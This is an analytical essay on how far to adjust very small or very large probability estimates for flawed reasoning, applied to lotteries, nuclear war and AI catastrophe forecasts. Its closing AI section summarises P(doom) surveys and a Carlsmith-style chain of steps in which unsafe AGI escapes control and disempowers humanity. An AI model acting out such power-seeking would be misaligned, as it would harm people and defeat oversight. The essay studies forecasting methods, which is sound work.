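In the comments, komponisto gives the example of a marble statue waving its arm. Physicists can calculate the extremely small chance that its molecules all happen to move the right way, and komponisto thinks it would be silly to raise that figure to 1% just because surveys show that people are overconfident. Another commenter replies that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate hoax, which might have a one in a million chance.

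Both commenters can be right, because they are talking about different events. The chance that random motion makes the statue's arm wave can be as small as physics implies, but the chance of seeing a statue wave can't be smaller than the chance of a successful hoax. Estimates of catastrophe need to cover every route to the outcome, as the second figure does, because people want to know whether the Earth will survive, not just whether one particular process will destroy it.

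### Why doubt does not make lottery tickets a good buy

Another comment on *Advancing Certainty* applies Yudkowsky's test to lotteries. If somebody couldn't make a million statements like "I will not win the lottery" without being wrong once, how can they justify not buying a ticket when the jackpot is worth far more than a million times the price?

Another commenter points out that an error in calculating the odds doesn't make the ticket likely to win, so the chance of an error is not a lower limit on the chance of winning. Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a stated chance of one in 100 million of winning $10 million, and there is a 1% chance that the buyer has miscalculated the odds. If a miscalculation guaranteed a win, the ticket would be worth about $100,000. But if the chance of winning after a miscalculation is one in ten million, the overall chance is only about 1.09 in 100 million,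 and the ticket is worth about 11 cents.

For the ticket to be worth a dollar, the chance of winning after a miscalculation would have to be about one in 110,000. If the lottery sold ten million tickets for each draw, about 90 would then win the jackpot each time, and the organisers and players would notice. The record of past draws therefore limits the fallback probability as well as supporting the stated odds.

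### When a tiny probability is justified

Ord and colleagues don't reject all very small probabilities. They cite Yudkowsky's remark that lotteries would be impossible to run if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. For example, when players choose six numbers from 49, each ticket has a one in 13,983,816 chance of matching all six. If players buy 14 million tickets for each of 100 draws, the organisers should see about 100 winning tickets. If the true chance were ten times higher, they would see about 1,000.

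If an event never happens in n independent trials, the trials alone show with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n. Supporting a probability of one in a billion this way would take about three billion trials, and few risks have a record that long. People who use the cosmic ray argument look for that many trials in nature.

A tested mechanism can justify a tiny probability with far fewer trials than it would take to measure that probability directly. The chance of getting 30 heads in a row with a fair coin is about one in 1.07 billion. A few thousand tosses can support this estimate by showing that heads come up about half the time and that one toss doesn't affect the next.

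But suppose that one coin in a million has heads on both sides. Somebody who picks a coin at random then has about a one in a million chance of getting 30 heads in a row, roughly a thousand times the one in a billion calculated for a fair coin. That calculation is still correct, but there is a much more likely way to get the same result. If the coin has ever come up tails, it can't have two heads, and one in a billion is reasonable again. Testing the expected mechanism is therefore not enough without also ruling out more likely routes to the outcome.

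Physicists couldn't test Hawking radiation the way they could test a coin, so the collider's safety case also needed the evidence from white dwarfs.

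## Nuclear war estimates

The yearly risk that nuclear war drives humanity extinct is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone:

P(extinction through war) = P(war) × P(extinction | war)

Most estimates of the chance of nuclear war lie between about 1 in 2,000 and a few in 100 per year. Allowing for the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is flawed changes these figures very little. Some estimates of the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity are below one in a million, and the same allowance can make those estimates thousands of times higher.

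"War" has to mean the same thing in both parts of the formula. A war that kills ten million people in one region is more likely than one in which the United States and Russia fire all their nuclear weapons, but it is much less likely to end humanity.

### What the record since 1945 shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows how likely 81 years without nuclear use would be if the risk had been the same every year.

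| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out, at 95% confidence, a constant yearly chance above about 3.6%. It is much weaker evidence about lower values, favouring a yearly chance of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one. People would survive most nuclear wars to record them, so this evidence doesn't have the survival bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the evidence about vacuum decay.

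Near misses provide some further evidence. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to a coin toss, with heads meaning nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the coin teetered on its edge. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo after American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the submarine would have fired.

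### Chains of events that lead to war

In 2008 Hellman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Stanford, estimated the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war at between 0.02% and 0.5%. He considered only one route, a new crisis over Cuba, and therefore called the range a lower bound. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains the calculation, which has four steps:

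| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| A major crisis follows | One third | One of the three led to the crisis of 1962 |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| Full-scale war follows | 10% to 50% | The values that his total implies |

The opinions behind the third step varied widely. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers had not known about the nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Bundy's estimate is a good example of model error, since it left out two of the most likely routes to nuclear war.

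Hellman later replaced the chain with a simpler argument. He reasons that a risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through the 66 years from 1955 to 2021. He considers 0.1% too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. At the past rate, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. He settles on about 1%, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

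The lower limit is less secure than the upper one. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, puts the chance that a crisis like 1962's leads to full-scale war at more than 10%. If such a crisis happens once in 66 years and has exactly a 10% chance of causing a war, the yearly risk is 0.15%. A yearly risk of a third of a percent would require a 22% chance per crisis, unless smaller crises and accidents made up the difference.

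Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches a nuclear attack in response. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. In most branches, sensors have to give a false warning, officers have to treat it as serious, and leaders have to order a launch before anybody discovers the mistake. From 1977 to 1983, American sensors produced between 43 and 255 warnings a year that called for a first check, but no more than two a year reached the next level of review.

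Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times. The median result was a 0.9% chance of war per year and the average was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the interval ran from 0.001% to 5%.

The interval is so wide partly because there is little evidence about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false warning that had made a leader consider a nuclear response, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the known cases. After one case without a launch, this method gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch next time.

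They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the total may still be too low because the model omits many ways for a war to start. They also checked their average against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but that record could rule out only a yearly chance above about 8%. The top of their interval, 7%, now looks unlikely, because if that had been the chance every year since 1975, the world would have had only about a 2.5% chance of reaching 2026 without such a war.

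### What experts and forecasters expect

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while the median in a sample of the American public was 10%. A later article on the survey, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports the same medians for the experts and superforecasters.

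These answers are easier to compare with the models and with the 2022 forecasting tournament if they are converted to yearly figures. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's chain | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman's later estimate | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
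| Barrett and colleagues | Launch after a false alarm | 0.02% to 7%, median 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, public | Ten million deaths | About 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Ten million deaths | About 0.26% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Ten million deaths | About 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | Deaths of a tenth of humanity | About 0.12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Deaths of a tenth of humanity | About 0.06% |

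The surveys give lower figures than the models, even though the surveys cover wars between any countries, started in any way. This might mean that the models exaggerate the risk, or that the people surveyed gave too much weight to the long peace. The eighty-one years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence for the superforecasters' rate over Hellman's, since they would have had a 96% chance at the superforecasters' rate and a 44% chance at Hellman's.

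### Correcting a figure of about 1%

Suppose that somebody accepts a yearly chance of 1% but thinks the argument for it has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. If it is, they would fall back to 0.5%, which lies between Hellman's figure and the experts'. The corrected estimate is

P(war) = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.9%

Even a one in five chance of a flaw lowers the estimate by only a tenth. The result would be 0.81% with the superforecasters' 0.05% as the fallback and about 1.5% with 3.6%, the highest figure consistent with the record, but no sensible policy would depend on the difference.

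News can change an estimate of nuclear risk far more than the correction for flawed arguments. According to Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

An argument that nuclear deterrence is almost perfectly safe would need a much larger correction. Hellman suggests that a yearly risk of one in 100 million, similar to that of an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, would be acceptable. If someone claimed that nuclear war was this unlikely, a 20% chance that their argument is flawed, with a yearly risk of 0.5% if it is, would raise their estimate to 0.1%, which is 100,000 times as high.

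### Grilo's estimate of extinction

Vasco Grilo estimates the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² per year, or about one in 170 billion. This figure covers the years up to 2050 and combines two estimates, one based on a chain of events and the other on the history of war.

The chain has three steps:

- **A nuclear attack, 1.31% a year.** Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29% chance of one before 2050.
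- **Too little food for the world, 4.22% if there is an attack.** Soot from burning cities would reduce harvests. Grilo simulated a million wars with different numbers of explosions, targets and amounts of soot. He counted food production as insufficient if it fell below about 1,900 kilocalories per person per day.
- **Extinction, one in a million if there is too little food.** A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one in a million chance of extinction in any one year. Grilo also means this number to cover unknown dangers.

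Multiplying them gives 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

For the historical estimate, Grilo calculated the combatants who died in wars each year, including from disease and starvation, as a share of the world's population. He fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to these figures and used each one to estimate the annual probability of a war killing everyone. The median of these probabilities was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. He then took the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

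For probabilities this small, taking the geometric mean is practically the same as averaging log-odds. If the two estimates come from rival models and a reader gives each model a 50% chance of being right, the linear average is appropriate. It is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 47 times the geometric mean.

Other estimates are far higher than Grilo's. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2050. That is about one in 280,000 per year, or 600,000 times Grilo's figure. The median nuclear expert gave 0.12%. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 100,000 per year, which is 1.7 million times Grilo's figure, though his estimate also includes catastrophes that people survive.

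The tournament forecasts suggest that the disagreement is mostly about what happens after a war begins. Dividing the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity gives about one in 180. For the nuclear experts, the ratio is about one in 28. These ratios are only rough guides, because the two medians may come from different forecasters, but both are thousands of times higher than the one in a million that Grilo uses even for a war that leaves too little food.

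### The allowance for unknown dangers

One critic objected that a species' average lifespan does not indicate its chances of surviving a famine. If humanity's risk of extinction is one in a million per year in ordinary times and also one in a million after a nuclear war, then nuclear war adds no risk.

Grilo replied that people are normally much safer than other mammals because they produce far more food than they need, and that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary species. This makes his figure consistent, but it doesn't justify using an average over good and bad years. If mammal species died out only in the worst year in every 1,000, a species with an average yearly risk of one in a million would have a one in 1,000 chance of extinction in such a year.

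There is also a serious argument for a low estimate. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and a war would leave many of these places untouched. Some of the tournament's forecasters pointed out that New Zealand, Madagascar and the highlands of Papua New Guinea are unlikely targets. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, roughly the summer population of Antarctica. Unequal access to food would be terrible for most people, but it could help some groups survive a shortage that would kill everyone if they shared equally. Luke Oman, who has worked on simulations of nuclear winter, guessed that even a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have a one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction.

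Even so, Grilo's allowance leaves out some unknowns. It applies only after a global food shortage, so it gives no weight to routes without one, such as a country releasing a secret stock of biological weapons during the war. Combining the chain with the historical estimate then lowers the result by a factor of 93. An allowance for everything missing from the model should apply to the final figure, because the way the estimates are combined may also be wrong.

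### Can anyone be that sure?

Another critic asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on independent topics and expect to be wrong only once. The critic also asked whether Grilo was 99.99% sure that his model accounted for every way civilisation could collapse quickly that a nuclear war would have at least a 0.001% chance of causing.

The second question is easier to answer because it separates the probability that the model is flawed from the probability of extinction if it is. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the model has missed such a danger, a 0.001% chance that a war would then cause extinction, and a 1% chance of a war each year. The product of these probabilities is 10⁻¹¹, which alone exceeds Grilo's estimate.

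Grilo replied that the objection proved too much, because the human body is also very complicated, yet the chance that a person will grow ten metres tall is astronomically small. Being unsure about nuclear war might mean the risk is lower than he thinks, since there is no limit to how small a probability can be.

The critic replied that people have measured billions of human beings but have never seen a full-scale nuclear war. Grilo's position is more like that of someone who has to estimate the chance of a ten-metre adult after seeing only a few thousand monkeys and one human infant. The monkeys represent conventional wars and the infant represents the Second World War. The observer also knows that one of these creatures occasionally mutates into a new species, which represents the effect of new technology.

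Somebody else pointed out that the case against ten-metre people comes from physics, not statistics. Weight rises faster than the strength of bones and muscles, so a body of that size and shape couldn't support itself. Statistics alone can mislead even at much smaller heights. If men's heights followed a bell curve with an average of 172 centimetres and a standard deviation of 8, the chance of a man being taller than 242 centimetres would be about one in 10¹⁸. Yet several people born since 1980 have been taller than that, usually because of a pituitary gland disorder, which the bell curve doesn't account for.

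Grilo answered that he had studied the deadliest years of war directly, rather than extrapolating from a curve fitted to ordinary years. This is a better method, but there are few deadly years to study, and none included a war between countries with large nuclear arsenals. He found no clear trend since 1400 in the share of humanity killed by wars, and noted that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy had fallen by 89% since 1962. Both facts make it less likely that future wars will be much worse than past ones. But even a small chance that nuclear weapons have changed the upper limit on how deadly a war can be would outweigh an estimate of one in 16 trillion.

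### How much weight the pessimistic models get

One of Grilo's 111 distributions was a power law, which gave a yearly extinction risk of 0.0122%, or about one in 8,200. He argued that critics couldn't simply give such a model some weight and let it determine the answer, because the weight has to be justified by how well the model fits the evidence. He also objected that, under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach eight billion deaths as a war that has killed eight billion is to reach 80 billion, which is more people than the world has.

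This shows that the power law must fail somewhere, but it might hold until everyone is dead. The limited data on the worst wars can't easily distinguish a power law from curves that fall faster. One critic doubted that such data could ever justify odds of more than about 100 to 1 in favour of a particular shape. A 1% weight on the power law would by itself give a yearly risk of about one in 800,000.

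Grilo's median doesn't show how much the estimate depends on this choice. With 111 results, the median is the 56th, so the 55 highest could all be raised to a 100% probability of extinction without changing it. In a weighted average, the power law's contribution alone would exceed Grilo's historical estimate unless the power law had less than about a one in two billion chance of being right.

He was right to reject the opposite method of giving every model the same weight. In his example, 33 models give risks below one in ten trillion and a 34th gives 0.0219%. An equal average comes to about one in 155,000, which depends almost entirely on the choice to include the last model. A better answer would require evidence about which distributions describe wars well. The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of distribution. Grilo found that a power law fitted only to the 33 deadliest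 years between 1400 and 2000 gave a risk of about one in six billion.

### Missing 99.9998% of the risk

Grilo also argued that if the superforecasters were right, his model must have missed 99.9998% of the risk, which he would find very surprising. His critic disagreed that this would be surprising. If somebody writes a program to print random digits and the first 200 are all zeros, the calculated chance of that result is one in 10²⁰⁰. But the program almost certainly has a bug, so the calculation leaves out nearly all of the real chance of seeing 200 zeros.

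The correction formula supports the critic on this point, because when the stated estimate is this low, almost all of the risk can come from cases where the model is wrong. A missing share of 99.9998% therefore isn't evidence for or against the higher estimate. Grilo could still reasonably ask his critics for a detailed model that gives a much higher risk.

Although their figures differed, both sides agreed that an estimate should allow for unknown dangers, but they disagreed about how large the allowance should be. Grilo accepted that an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ would be far too confident, and said that his own figure would have been many orders of magnitude lower without this allowance.

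### Correcting the chance that a war ends humanity

Suppose a detailed study concludes that a full-scale nuclear war would have a one in a billion chance of causing extinction. If there is a 1% chance that the study is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after a war if it is, then

P(extinction | war) = 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The chance of extinction rises by a factor of about 10,000, to 1 in 100,000. The earlier correction for the chance of war assumed a flaw was 20 times as likely, but changed that estimate by only a tenth.

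The next table shows the result for other fallback probabilities, and the yearly risk if the chance of war is 0.9%.

| Chance of extinction after a war if the study is flawed | Corrected chance of extinction after a war | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 110 million |
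| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Without the correction, the yearly risk would be about one in 110 billion. The corrected figures are all higher than that but lower than the median superforecaster's one in 280,000. With a 0.9% chance of war, reaching the superforecaster figure would require something like a 10% chance that the study is flawed and, if it is, a one in 250 chance that a war would cause extinction. A reader could therefore think that Grilo's estimate is much too low and that the superforecasters' is too high.

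Grilo made his estimate to compare nuclear war with other dangers. He guessed that the yearly extinction risk from AI was one in 100,000, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war, and advised donors who wanted to prevent extinction to concentrate on AI. If the yearly nuclear risk is one in 11 million, the ratio falls to about 110. AI still ranks higher, but work on nuclear risk could make up a difference of that size if it were much cheaper or more likely to succeed.

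A nuclear war could also damage humanity's future without causing extinction. One critic agreed with Grilo that direct extinction was very unlikely, but worried that a war might weaken democracies and leave a dictatorship in control of powerful new technology. Including such outcomes requires a new stated estimate and a new fallback probability, because an argument that some people would survive gives little evidence about how they would be governed.

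### C. P. Snow's certainty

Some nuclear forecasts have been too high. In an essay on the Cato Institute's website, John Mueller recalls that in 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would explode over the next decade. Snow meant explosions in war or by accident, since countries were already testing bombs regularly, and no such explosion happened in that decade.

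Snow was arguing for an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, beginning with a ban on tests. He admitted that an agreement would carry risks, but thought disaster was certain without one. The arms race continued, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, so the 1960s did not quite match the future without an agreement that he had described.

If Snow had allowed a 10% chance that his argument was flawed, and a 20% chance of an explosion within ten years if it was, his estimate would have been

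P(explosion) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%

Higher flaw probabilities would have lowered it further:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of an explosion by 1970 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 96% | 4% |
| 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 30% | 76% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

A forecast of 92% would still have been poor, and it would have supported the same policy. The correction can't turn a bad argument into a good estimate unless the reader already seriously doubts the argument. But it would have made the forecast possible to revise. Someone who gave a 92% chance of an explosion could conclude in 1970 that the argument had been flawed and return to their fallback estimate. If they had been literally certain, they would have seen an event they had given zero probability, and the rules of probability don't determine what to believe after that.

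Mueller (2010) lists several similar failures in *Atomic Obsession*. In 1974 a scientist expected a nuclear explosion to kill many people every four or five years. Even at one such explosion every five years, the chance of none by 2026 would have been about one in 33,000, so the forecast rate was almost certainly far too high. In 1979 a prominent political scientist thought the world was moving inevitably towards a third world war.

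Mueller concludes that people have worried far too much about nuclear weapons. His examples show that confident predictions of nuclear disaster can be badly wrong, but he chose them because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. They also don't show that the risk was negligible. At Hellman's rate of 1% a year, the world had about a 90% chance of avoiding nuclear war over the ten years in Snow's prediction.

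## AI catastrophe estimates

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), range from well under 1% to more than 99.99%. People also disagree about what counts as doom.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Experts answered for two possible futures: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) gives the superforecasters' medians from the same survey but doesn't say which future they assume.

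| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |

For someone who thought the two futures equally likely, the experts' medians would suggest a chance of roughly 6% by 2100.

The superforecasters thought smaller disasters more likely than the experts did. Their median probability of AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. Dividing each group's figure for a global catastrophe by its figure for a smaller disaster gives about one in 80 for the superforecasters. For the experts, it gives one in 62 if progress is slow and one in 12 if it is rapid. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that the groups disagree mainly about how far a disaster would spread. Some participants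 expected early incidents to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)* describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an average probability of about 14% to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within 100 years. Including loss of power can raise an estimate well above the chance of extinction alone. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting on *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), put his own P(doom) at 20% to 30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. Most of his figure comes from futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer control what happens to them.

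The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given an estimate at the top of the range, 99.999999%, which leaves a one in 100 million chance of avoiding doom. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anybody uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people. A reader who fully accepted this claim, but saw only a 60% chance of anybody building such an AI, would put the risk from this source at 60%.

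### Judgements that already allow for error

People who state a P(doom) have often already allowed for flaws in the reasoning. One commenter on *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) describes finding the arguments for high estimates persuasive, then lowering their own estimate to about 5% because such arguments can mislead. Adjusting that 5% again for the same reason would count the risk of flawed arguments twice.

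Correcting twice with the same flaw probability f and fallback probability b gives

(1−f)[(1−f)p + fb] + fb = (1−f)²p + [1 − (1−f)²]b

Correcting an estimate twice for the chance that its argument is flawed has the same effect as correcting it once with a flaw probability of 1 − (1−f)², which is nearly 2f when f is small. Here f is the probability that the argument is flawed, and b is the probability of catastrophe if it is. If an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, f is 20% and b is 5%, one correction lowers the estimate to 80%. A second lowers it to 65%, as if the argument had a 36% chance of being flawed. With f at 10% and b at 5%, an estimate of 0.01% rises to 0.51% after one correction and 0.96% after two.

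Yampolskiy's figure seems to come directly from his argument that nobody can keep control of a much more intelligent AI forever, without allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed. If the figure did allow for that, and the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument were 20%, he would have to put the chance of a flaw at no more than one in 80 million.

The survey medians are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters wrote for the 2022 tournament and found that they were not using quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed, so their figures seem to be overall judgements. Some superforecasters apparently distrusted the case for AI risk because it was abstract and needed many steps, even where they could not name a specific mistake. Their low figures are closer to a fallback probability, reached after discounting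 a danger argument, than to the output of a safety argument.

In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, an online discussion, one participant finds it "highly suspicious" that superforecasters give low percentages for every kind of existential risk. If all these figures came from a general habit of expecting nothing dramatic, they would provide little evidence about AI. That would be a reason to give the superforecasters less weight, but adding a standard correction to their median would still be a mistake if they had already allowed for being wrong. It would be better to ask them what they would estimate if their main reasons were sound, and how likely they think those reasons are to be wrong.

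### Correcting both ends

Suppose that Yampolskiy's figure is the output of an argument with a 5% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if it were. The corrected estimate is

P(X) = 0.95 × 99.999999% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 96%

At the high end of the estimates, allowing for a flawed argument raises the chance of escaping catastrophe from one in 100 million to one in 25. At the low end, a single correction raises the safety argument's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Neither result moves to the middle of the range, and the two still imply very different policies.

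Doubt about an argument that catastrophe is likely can make the probability of catastrophe negligible only if the doubt is overwhelming. Suppose the argument gives catastrophe a probability of p and has a probability f of being flawed. Even if catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument failed, the corrected estimate would still be (1−f)p. The table starts from a stated estimate p of almost 100%.

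| Chance that the danger argument is flawed | Corrected estimate if b is 20% | If b is 1% | If b is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 28% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 20.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 20.1% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

To dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe, a reader needs to be nearly certain that the argument for it fails and to have a separate reason to think that catastrophe is very unlikely without that argument. Pointing out that clever arguments are sometimes wrong does not provide that certainty or that separate reason.

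In his 2025 article, Robins calls any P(doom) below 1% or above 99% overconfident. This rule is too simple. An argument that catastrophe is impossible still leaves a risk of fb, so the estimate should be at least 1% if, say, f and b are both 10%. Somebody with good evidence that b is only 1% could reasonably give an estimate well below 1%.

### Robins's two attempts

Liam Robins, a mathematics student when he wrote his first article, shows every step of his estimate. He started from the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them.

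Robins gave a probability for each claim where he could. He saw a 15% chance that by 2040 nobody would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks. He gave 30% to the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness, and 20% to the claim that people would spot a dangerous AGI and stop it in time. Together, his answers implied a 30.63% chance of doom.

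Robins thought that other evidence should reduce this figure, and multiplied it by three numbers:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had not come true
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought doom was very unlikely
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials were behaving as if the risk were small

The result was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%. He later revised the starting figure to about 37.5%, which raised the result to 3.38%.

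Robins called these numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how much more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it should be multiplied by the odds of the claim. Robins multiplied it by the probability instead. His starting probability of 0.3063 corresponds to odds of 0.3063/0.6937, or about 0.44. Multiplying these odds by all three factors gives odds of about 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%. For the revised figure, the same calculation gives 5.1% rather than 3.38%.

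Multiplying the probability has a worse effect on high estimates. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so, as one commenter noticed, the result could not have exceeded 9% whatever Robins had concluded about the 11 claims. In terms of the correction, this is equivalent to assuming a 91% chance that the argument is flawed and no chance of doom if it is. Multiplying the odds instead would have reduced a starting estimate of 99% only to about 90%.

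The three factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom have failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their low estimates probably reflect both facts already. Applying only the superforecaster factor to the odds would have given 8.1%. The other two factors cut this by more than half, partly by counting the same evidence again.

Another commenter questioned the superforecaster evidence. Robins had cited an average of 0.12% from a 2023 study, but the study deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. It also defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy left.

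In August 2026 Robins wrote that his method had been "completely wrong". He dropped two of the adjustments. Religious prophets and cranks had made most of the failed predictions of doom, he argued, while leading scientists were warning about AI. Developers and officials had also become much more vocal about the danger, and he no longer thought that their earlier silence had meant much. He had also changed some of his answers on the Doom Train, which raised its output to 42.22%. He then gave the superforecasters' 0.88% a weight of 60%:

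0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

This estimate comes from the correction formula with f at 60% and b at 0.88%. Most of the increase since 2025 comes from the new method, because applying it to the old figure of 37.5% would have given 15.5%.

The two probabilities in this sum are for different events. Robins's figure is for doom after AGI arrives, which he expects by 2040, but he gives no clear date for the doom itself. The superforecasters' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their figure for 2100 might be a better match, but using it would raise the result only to 18.3%. Also changing the outcome from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction would lower b, but the total could not fall below 16.9%.

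The 60% weight matters far more. Robins admits that it is largely arbitrary, and that he could have averaged log-odds instead, which would have given about 5%. A weight of 80% on the superforecasters would give 9.1%, and 94% would give his old figure of 3.38%. The 60% also may not be his probability of having made a serious mistake, since he describes it as how much he trusts the superforecasters compared with himself. They could be right about the risk even if he is right about several of the steps.

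Robins's step-by-step figures may be less stable than they look. Shapira reports in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that Robins's P(doom) rose from 3% to 8% during a single debate about the same list of claims. Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable, but readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact value of an estimate that more than doubles in one conversation.

### Multiplying six steps

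Many estimates break a catastrophe into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described six that would have to happen by 2070 for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe. He put the overall chance at about 5%, and later at about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, adapted his steps for a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Respondents estimated the probability of each step, assuming that somebody would invent AGI and that the earlier steps had happened.

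| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity loses power | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

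The third step is included because the survey covered only AI that escapes control, not people who use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. The six averages multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall chance, respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%.

Small errors compound in a chain like this. If the right value at every step were a tenth lower, the product would fall from 18.7% to about 10%. Changing only the fifth step from 57% to 76%, the average among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, would raise the product from 18.7% to 25%.

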